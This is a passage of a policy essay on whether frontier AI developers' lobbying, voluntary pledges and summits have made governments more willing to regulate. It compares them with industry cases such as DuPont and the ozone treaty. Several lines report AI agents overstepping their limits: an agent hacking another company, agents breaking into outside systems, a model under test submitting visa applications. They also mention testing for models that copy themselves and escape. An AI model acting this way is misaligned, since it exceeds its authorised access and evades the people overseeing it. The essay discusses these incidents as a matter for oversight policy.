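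Lobbyists may also see their allies most because opponents refuse to meet them, or because they want to stop an ally from wavering. Counting meetings cannot distinguish these explanations from a subsidy.

According to Hall and Deardorff's theory, a developer that wants stricter rules should look for legislators who already want them but lack the staff to write them. For example, it could draft a workable definition of an independent auditor, or answer the claim that audits would expose trade secrets. Such help could decide whether a bill survives. But if no legislator wants audits, the developer has nobody to help, however many meetings it gets. Rivals can give the same help to legislators who oppose audits.

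The developer's choice of partners may also matter. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies change their rules in response to comments, especially from coalitions of diverse organizations. A developer that signs a letter with unions, universities and consumer groups might achieve more than one that writes alone. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns on federal agencies, found that coalitions did better when they mobilized more members of Congress, but that the members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by private interests such as business.

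### Quiet issues and loud ones

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business is strongest when voters aren't paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters cared about takeover law, so politicians gained little by learning about it. They deferred to managers, who understood the subject and often helped write the rules in specialist committees. Journalists relied on the managers' expertise too. When voters start to care about an issue, politicians have more to gain from opposing business, and its expertise and contacts give it less influence.

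Research on US rulemaking offers some support for this. Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups' influence. Attention from Congress isn't the same as attention from voters, though, since a committee can watch an agency closely while the public ignores it.

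In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith found that business does not do best when companies all agree. He examined issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took a position. Because the Chamber represents so many kinds of company, it can take a strong stand only on issues that affect nearly all of them, such as labor law. Unions, political parties and the press care about these issues too, so voters hear about them and politicians have to consider the next election. Smith concluded that a united business community wins when public opinion and election results favor it, and can lose when they don't. But he studied business as a whole, and his conclusion may not apply to AI developers, who could all agree on a technical rule without any voter noticing.

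Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and whether policy changed (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). This is compatible with Culpepper's theory, which concerns who gets their way rather than whether policy changes. Public attention could help one proposal pass and block another, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

### One developer asks for audits

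Suppose a senator introduces a bill requiring frontier developers to admit independent auditors, which is step 3 on the scale of strictness. One developer supports the bill and its rivals oppose it. The theories make different predictions depending on whether voters are paying attention.

| Theory | Low salience | High salience |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy (Hall and Deardorff) | The developer helps the sponsor write a better bill, and the rivals help her opponents | The same happens, but the sponsor has more helpers, so the developer adds less |
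| Competing sides (Baumgartner and colleagues) | The bill probably fails, because the rivals only have to prevent a change | Attention does not rescue the bill, but support from the president might |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | Legislators defer to the industry's experts, who now disagree with each other | Legislators follow voters, so the bill has a good chance if voters want audits |
| Business unity (Smith) | The split between companies gives lobbying more room to decide the result | Public opinion and elections matter more than which companies object |

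When few people are following the issue, the developer's support could be valuable because it ends the industry's united opposition, especially if the developer has already let auditors in. The likely result is still a compromise over details, such as letting each company choose its own auditor. A visible split may also keep public attention low by making the bill look like a dispute between competitors.

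Now suppose an accident has put AI on the front pages. Voters want action, and legislators who ignored the bill are looking for something to support. The developer's private advice matters less, because the legislators would probably act without it. The advice may still affect which bill they choose, especially if the developer helped write a good one before the accident.

A developer's advice should have the most effect when voters aren't paying attention to an issue, which is also when the Overton window constrains politicians least. Once voters are paying attention, the developer has to persuade the public as well. This is a problem for the claim that developers can widen the window through private meetings.

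### What the studies miss

Few of these studies measured a change in the range of acceptable policies. Research on rulemaking usually starts after an agency has published a proposal, when it has already rejected many alternatives. Studies of comments measure whether the text moved toward what a group wanted. A group could get every change it wanted without making any new policy acceptable.

Baumgartner and colleagues came closer, because they checked whether anyone had changed how people understood an issue. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), this happened on only four of the 98 issues, which suggests that lobbyists rarely change the terms of a debate quickly. But four years is a short time for this kind of change, and Overton's own example, school choice in Michigan, took longer.

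The sample of 98 issues was also limited to what lobbyists were already working on, so it could not include an idea so far outside the window that no organization lobbied for it. The study therefore could not show how such an idea first becomes respectable enough to attract a lobbyist, which is the step that developers' supporters most need to explain.

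## What happened when other industries helped write their own rules?

Case histories can follow a policy from the first warnings to the effects of the law, a longer period than most studies of lobbying cover. In four well-documented cases, companies helped design limits on their own business: the chemical company DuPont in the treaty that protects the ozone layer, a coalition of large companies in a US climate bill, chemical manufacturers in a safety code, and food and drink companies in an English public health scheme. Company participation plausibly helped bring about strict binding rules only in the ozone case.

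### DuPont and the ozone treaty

CFCs were cheap chemicals that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. DuPont had about half of the US market and a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health, but argued against regulation in the meantime. Shoppers turned away from aerosols, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned non-essential uses of CFCs. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business as a result, according to Smith (1998), who analyzed the ethics of the company's strategy. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped found an industry alliance to resist them. It also stopped funding research on substitutes,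 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace DuPont's change of position to the following year. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's own scientists found that growing production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested. A DuPont manager and the director of the industry alliance believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favor of a worldwide limit, though it wanted any phase-out to take 20 to 30 years and the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol, signed a year later, required a 50 percent cut by 2000.

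DuPont also stood to make money. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity and brought in only 2 percent of the company's sales. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few competitors could make them. But it needed governments to restrict CFCs before anyone would buy the substitutes. A treaty would also bind the European producers, which had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the American ban. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes Mostafa Tolba, a former head of the UN Environment Programme, linking the industry's support to the expiry of CFC patents. That may explain the thin margins but not the timing of that support, since Smith dates the expiry to the 1940s.

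In early 1988, when senators urged DuPont to stop making CFCs, the company replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. In March, an expert panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect made the commercial decision in 1986. Smith reports, though, that DuPont made a concerted effort to develop substitutes only in 1988, once the treaty had guaranteed a market for them.

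The rules then became much stricter. Falkner (2005) describes the 1987 treaty as only a partial solution and stresses the changes that followed. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to move faster. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that the phase-out had reached 98 percent by 2010. DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, and electronics manufacturers switched to other cleaning methods instead of waiting for a new DuPont product. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could not compete in the new markets. Governments rejected a proposal to make the big companies license their technology.

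The ozone hole and the EPA's demands came before DuPont changed its position, so DuPont did not start the shift in what governments would consider. But it had told officials for a decade that wider limits were impractical. Once the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, the EPA and environmental groups had a much stronger case for a complete phase-out. Smith suggests that without such assurances some nations might not have signed. Of the four cases, DuPont's is the best evidence that a company's participation can widen the range of acceptable policy.

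### A climate bargain that died in the Senate

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) was a coalition of large environmental organizations and companies, including BP, Duke Energy and Caterpillar. It launched publicly in 2007 to push for a cap-and-trade law. Under cap and trade, the government limits total carbon emissions, lowers that limit over time, and lets companies trade permits to emit. A power plant that can cut its emissions cheaply sells permits to one that can't.

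The companies had reasons to want a law they had helped write. The courts had affirmed the EPA's power to regulate greenhouse gases, and both presidential candidates in 2008 supported some version of cap and trade. USCAP's environmental groups needed Republican votes because Democrats from coal and oil states were likely to vote no. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the plan was for business to win those votes.

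The USCAP coalition published a detailed blueprint for climate legislation in January 2009. The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill that June by 219 votes to 212. *Enemy of my enemy when firms support climate change regulation* describes the bill as modeled directly on USCAP's draft. But the Senate needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and no Republican senator would support any version. The majority leader gave up in July 2010.

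In *Naming the Problem*, the best-known diagnosis of the bill's failure, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that USCAP's leaders bargained with other insiders and spent money on advertising while their opponents organized voters. In the summer of 2009, conservative Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress at local meetings, and the bill's supporters responded with a hurried public relations campaign. Skocpol compares this with the campaign for health reform, which combined lobbying in Washington with organizing outside it and won in the same Congress. She accepts that reformers will still need to compromise with business, but thinks a broader movement also has to press politicians.

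Many of USCAP's supporters blamed the recession, or President Obama for putting health care first. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* adds that without the filibuster, or with the recession at another time, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's strategy. This is a fair warning against reading too much into one defeat, but USCAP knew about the filibuster from the start, and the recession did not stop health reform. The comparison with health reform also has a weakness, which Skocpol partly concedes. Democrats were divided on carbon by region, and it is unclear that more organizing would have won over a senator from a coal state.

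It is also unclear whether the companies sincerely wanted regulation. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, objects that scholars have assumed, without investigating, that companies prefer market-based regulation to no regulation. A company might join negotiations over a carbon cap because it wants one, or because it would prefer no cap but expects one and wants it to be cheap. Both kinds of company sign the same blueprint while a law seems likely, but once the threat fades, the second kind has no reason to keep using money or favors to support the bill. DuPont's support for the ozone treaty was at least partly strategic and still proved useful, but the pressure on DuPont kept growing, while the pressure for a climate law collapsed in 2010.

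Skocpol thinks the campaign also left reformers worse off, because it mobilized opponents who went on to attack the EPA's existing powers. The range of climate policy that a Republican could safely support narrowed. The party's 2008 presidential nominee had repeatedly cosponsored bills to limit carbon, while its 2012 nominee, Mitt Romney, questioned whether humans were warming the planet. USCAP can't be the only cause, since Romney had turned against cap and trade during the 2008 primaries, before the coalition published its blueprint.

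### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry. The share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Basta reported in the trade press that some observers think the program was meant to head off extensive regulation.

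The program had six codes with over 100 management practices but set no emissions targets. Companies chose their own goals and graded their own progress. At the time of King and Lenox's 2000 study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies.

The study used reports on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants filed with the EPA between 1987 and 1996. It weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. It then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and subtracted this from the plant's actual emissions to get a score. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than its peers. A company's score was the average for its plants,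 weighted by production.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The second result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither test showed any sign that membership sped up improvement. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, which Lenox credited mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

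Later studies had mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that the program increased pollution, after correcting for the kinds of company that choose to join. Their work on accidents was more favorable to the program. The industry responded to criticism by replacing the old codes and introducing certification by outside auditors, which became mandatory for members in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 facilities before and after that change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents.

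The program did benefit the companies. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others less after the program began. The public had less say. The program's public advisory panel lasted only until 2000, according to Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics*, a critic's personal site.

### Pledges in place of rules in England

The British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organizations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work, for example to reduce salt or put calorie counts on menus. Supporters argued that pledges would be quicker and cheaper than legislation. In a 2013 parliamentary debate, one speaker called excluding industry from public health "far too purist a line" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 27th June 2013*, 2013).

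The health department paid for an independent evaluation, which examined whether the Deal led signatories to do anything they would not have done anyway. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Public Health Responsibility Deal unlikely to be an effective response* reports that the evaluators found most of the actions on alcohol were ineffective, poorly reported or already happening. *Getting England to be more physically active* reports that the Deal had probably motivated only 13 percent of the actions that organizations listed under a pledge to encourage active travel, such as walking and cycling. This figure is an estimate because the evaluators had to judge motives from the organizations' own plans.

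A voluntary scheme can't include measures its members reject, so the Deal left out people who wanted to raise the price of alcohol or restrict its marketing. The Health Foundation, a British charity, says the alcohol industry lobbied successfully against such policies. The government later planned to limit television and online advertising of unhealthy food, but not of alcohol. The Deal therefore did not rule out regulation forever, though nothing in the evaluation suggests that it helped.

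### When stricter rules followed

| Case | What companies asked for | What they stood to gain | Threat they faced | Who was left out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | A slow worldwide limit on CFCs | A market for costlier substitutes | Fast US cuts | Small producers in poorer countries | A binding phase-out, tightened repeatedly |
| USCAP | Cap and trade | A say in the design of the law | EPA rules or a harsher law | Voters outside Washington | A House bill and no law |
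| Responsible Care | Room to regulate themselves | Protection from each other's bad reputation | New rules after Bhopal | The public and, at first, outside auditors | Outside audits, but no clear effect on accidents |
| Responsibility Deal | Voluntary pledges | A role in health policy without new legal duties | Little, since the government preferred pledges | Advocates of price and marketing rules | Few new actions, and later limits on food advertising |

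A threat of regulation seems necessary but is not enough. DuPont changed its position when it expected the EPA to act without its consent. USCAP's members also faced a threat from the EPA, but the senators who blocked the bill did not, and their allies tried to take away the EPA's powers. The threat has to affect the people who can block a law, and they are often outside the negotiations.

Who bore the costs also mattered. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so few people had reason to fight the extra cost of substitutes. Carbon limits would hit coal and oil states hard. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the favorable conditions of the ozone treaty, because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits spread widely. They made this prediction a decade before USCAP existed, so it deserves more weight than an explanation devised after the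 bill failed.

The treaty also led DuPont to want stricter rules, because once it had invested in substitutes, it gained customers each time the rules tightened. A weak first agreement therefore led to stronger ones. DuPont's case may be unusual. *Who opposes climate regulation?* (2018), a study of the European market in carbon permits, argues that companies can grow more supportive of a policy while it is mild, then oppose it as it tightens. So a developer's support for disclosure duties is poor evidence that it would later support mandatory audits, unless audits would cost its rivals more or help it win customers.

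### What four cases can support

These four cases can't establish a general pattern. They aren't a random sample, and well-documented cases tend to be dramatic. Only one, DuPont's, led to strict rules with the companies' help. DuPont faced a threat, had a profitable substitute and had weak opponents all at once, so the cases can't show which of these conditions were necessary. They also cover different decades, countries and kinds of rule.

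Comparisons between similar cases are more informative. The Montreal Protocol covers both CFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) contrasts the pesticide's delayed phase-out with the quick end of CFCs, and calls the treaty a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers because it offered them new economic opportunities. Since the same treaty covered both chemicals, its design can't fully explain its success with CFCs.

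Like the members of Responsible Care, American nuclear power companies regulated themselves through an association, but a government regulator backed theirs. The association twice passed its safety assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite researchers who consider the program highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. They add that it involved fewer companies than Responsible Care, and that those companies faced less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason it succeeded.

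The ozone case is also the hardest to apply to AI. DuPont gave up a product that brought in 2 percent of its sales, and it had a more profitable one to sell instead. A frontier developer that accepted an enforced slowdown would be limiting its main product and would have no substitute.

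## Have hearings, pledges and summits made governments more willing to regulate?

A frontier developer's first famous request to Congress was for strict regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate subcommittee, where Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman said he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests to check, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape. Such licensing is step 4 on the scale of strictness, and Congress has never required anything close to it.

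Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that held that hearing, took up the idea. In September 2023 they published a framework for an AI law that included licensing by an independent body. Support from established politicians in both parties is one sign that an option has entered the Overton window. It is harder to tell whether Altman brought it there, because ChatGPT was already six months old when he testified and a well-known open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful models. Altman also didn't keep asking for licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

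Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed meetings on AI, called AI Insight Forums, in the autumn of 2023. About half of the 22 guests at the first one were current or former heads of technology companies, including Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. The others included union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. Agreeing to this didn't commit anyone to a particular policy, because someone who wants licensing and someone who wants a mild federal law to override the states can both raise a hand. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, and its most definite request was for $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI.

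Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado said after the 2026 midterm elections that too little had followed from those meetings. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He was arguing for a new committee, so he had a reason to stress the old approach's failure, but the record supports him. The forums gave companies excellent access and led to no safety law.

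### A pledge that briefly became a duty

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to protect model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The pledges carried no penalties, which is step 1, but the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, so they framed law as the expected next stage.

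About three months later, in October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which legally required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had been trained with that much computation at the time. The order was a narrow form of step 2 because companies would report to officials, not the public, and officials gained no power to stop a release.

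Biden had relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act, because Congress had passed no new one. That let him create the duty quickly, but it also let President Trump remove it quickly, by revoking the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute would have been much harder to undo, and WFTV reports that Biden's administration had called on lawmakers to develop their own policies after the order.

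The content of the pledges outlived the order. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the G7 group of wealthy democracies had "built heavily upon" the White House commitments when it wrote its own voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines a separate question, whether companies kept their word. It grades all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

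These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and companies have good reasons to say little about security. The average also includes companies that train no frontier models, for which some of the promises mattered less. Nor does a high score show that the pledge changed anything, because the rubric can't show whether companies would have acted anyway, a question the evaluators of England's Responsibility Deal asked. Still, if researchers can't tell from public information whether a company has kept a promise, voters and legislators can't hold the company to it.

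### How "safety" left the summits

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration set no rules, but it put the subject on the agenda of governments that had rarely discussed it.

Developers promised more at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised that before the following summit, in Paris, it would publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep those risks below its own limits. This was step 1, because each company set its own limits and nobody could punish a breach. It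 would have been step 4 if a government agency had set and enforced the limits.

The Paris summit deadline seems to have had some effect. Meta had been slow to publish a safety framework but released one a week before the summit opened. xAI had only a draft ready. Even without a penalty, a company has some reason to meet a deadline if journalists can check whether it did. The frameworks also later gave state legislators something to copy into law.

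The governments' interests had changed by the February 2025 summit in Paris, which the organizers called the AI Action Summit. Kraus describes its main results as investments of more than €100 billion, a statement on AI ethics that the United States and Britain refused to sign, and a speech in which Vice President JD Vance criticized "hand-wringing about safety". India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit.

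The G7 also moved away from safety. Its leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, from June 2025, does not contain the word "safety". In 2023 the G7's code of conduct had covered tests for biological threats and for models that replicate themselves. In the 2025 statement, the leaders instead expressed concern about power grids and about people who might miss out on the technology. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed a pledge to protect elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it.

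Word counts are a crude measure of policy. American states kept passing AI laws while the summits' focus shifted, and Kraus himself lists 18 new ones in California. "Safety" had also become a partisan word, and a politician who drops it may later support part of what it used to mean. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, complained about "so-called 'safety' standards" that he associated with censorship over race and gender. After the 2026 midterms, he hoped that the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

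The hosts' own actions are better evidence. If taking part in summits made governments more willing to regulate, the hosts should have been among the first to do it. Britain kept delaying its AI bill after Bletchley and published a plan for AI opportunities instead. South Korea did pass a law, which some commentators called far friendlier to innovation than the EU's AI Act. France signed the Bletchley declaration, but in late 2023 it also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models and argued for self-regulation. Kraus links this reversal to Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a minister under President Macron and warned that the cost of compliance could kill the company. The reversal came a year before Trump's election, so the change of government in Washington can't have caused it.

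Three hosts are too few to show whether summits make governments more willing to regulate. But the summits continued as governments first wanted AI rules and then lost interest in them, which suggests that the summits reflected what governments wanted more than they changed it.

### What lasted

The longest-lasting result of this period is a small group of government offices that can test AI models. Britain set aside £100 million in early 2023 for a task force that became its AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute that November, and by autumn 2024 both belonged to an international network with Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the European Union.

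The two largest institutes survived the turn against safety by changing their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute and dropped its plans to study bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so an office that came out of the safety summits now has a mandate to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

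The institutes began as voluntary arrangements, in which a developer chooses whether to hand over a model before release. They matter for stricter policy because a government can't run an audit regime, let alone block a release, without people who know how to test a model. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'* reports that in September 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to pass a set of safety protocols by the end of the year and suggested using the British ones as a template. A voluntary program thus gave a mainstream politician a template for binding rules. Warner thought the time was right because Americans' worries about AI had reached a "tipping point". The Straits Times attributes the sudden support for federal action to OpenAI's disclosure in July that one of its agents had hacked another company.

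### The White House Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments, but *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting and did not sign.

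The signatories agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
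3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

If a model under test finds a way onto the internet, the controls should raise an alarm, the internal team should find out whether the alarm was late, the auditor should judge whether the fix is good enough, and the board committee should hear about all of it. Nobody in these four layers works for the government, and none of the layers requires a report to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is also no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

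The Accord carries no penalties and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It is therefore on step 1, like the 2023 commitments, though the companies promised more this time. In 2023 they agreed to let outsiders test their models. Under the Accord, an outsider is also supposed to judge each company's controls, and the company's directors are supposed to hear the result.

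### The same day in the Senate

Senators had been discussing much stricter measures that month. A draft under negotiation would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). It therefore belongs on both step 4 and step 0. Kennedy, who had asked Altman for ideas in 2023, now wanted the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring every advanced model to have a company-controlled "kill switch". Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

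On the day of the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that he had introduced it with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and the request failed (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

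The timing offers little evidence that the Accord killed the bill. Warner and Kennedy both used unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, so neither defeat shows what a majority wanted. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill almost two weeks before the signing. Cruz was also negotiating a separate AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published early on the morning of September 29, reported that those talks had already stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement, and Warner had doubts about the bill because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. Senators may have felt less urgency because they knew the Accord was coming, but no public evidence shows this.

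### Deadlines without penalties

Trump's administration set up a task force to follow up on AI safety. Its first "action" came in October, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Two days after that article, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

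On December 3, task force members met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX now representing Musk's side, and agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House statement that CNA published.

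Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that said the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. Deadlines do make a pledge easier to check, as they did after Seoul. But the controls are supposed to monitor "critical areas", which the companies and the task force have not fully defined, as IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards, so the auditor may at first have nothing definite to judge the company against.

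### First step or replacement?

At the signing, Amodei and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, interpreted the Accord in opposite ways. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took as a declaration that the job was done. The text allows both readings, since the signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law and that they would follow them regardless. This is a weaker expectation of regulation than in 2023, when the companies promised to keep their commitments until regulation arrived.

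Comparing what companies offered with what governments could enforce makes the disagreement clearer.

| Stage | Step if a government had enforced it | Step in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, 2023 | 4 | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 to 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 2, with a promise close to 4 | 1 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 3 | 1 |

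People who see pledges as a first step can point to the middle column. Companies that once promised tests have now promised audits, and a legislator who wants to require audits can say that the leading developers have already accepted them. Several legislators do want to require them. Hickenlooper's priorities include "robust third-party evaluation requirements". Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, evidently still thinks legislation is needed after the Accord. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). He also wants Congress to pass his earlier bill, which would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of a dangerous system.

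Those who think voluntary commitments are replacing laws can point to the right-hand column, where only one entry rises above step 1, and that one lasted 15 months. Basu says the Accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the year's safety failures. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, who works on policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, says oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, relying on voluntary audits for a few years could do harm even if a law eventually follows.

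The two White House agreements suggest that the effect of a pledge depends on what the government receiving it wants. Biden's officials wanted rules, and within months they turned part of a pledge into a requirement. Trump has said he wants companies to police themselves, and two months after the Accord the companies had a list of dates. Most of the companies and many of the promises were the same in both agreements. This is only one comparison, and much else changed between 2023 and 2026, including the models, but it is evidence against the idea that cooperation alone makes an unwilling government more willing to regulate.

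Voters may matter more than either agreement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But the new Senate majority of 56 to 44 is four votes short of overcoming a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so any audit law will need Republican votes. Republicans can oppose such a law on the grounds that six companies have already promised audits, or support it because it only requires what those companies promised.

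## Have developers changed which laws can pass?

While Congress debated, three American states and the European Union passed binding laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Developers lobbied on all of them, and several of their letters are public. Readers can compare what a company requested in these letters with what the final law required, which is rarely possible for private meetings.

### SB 1047

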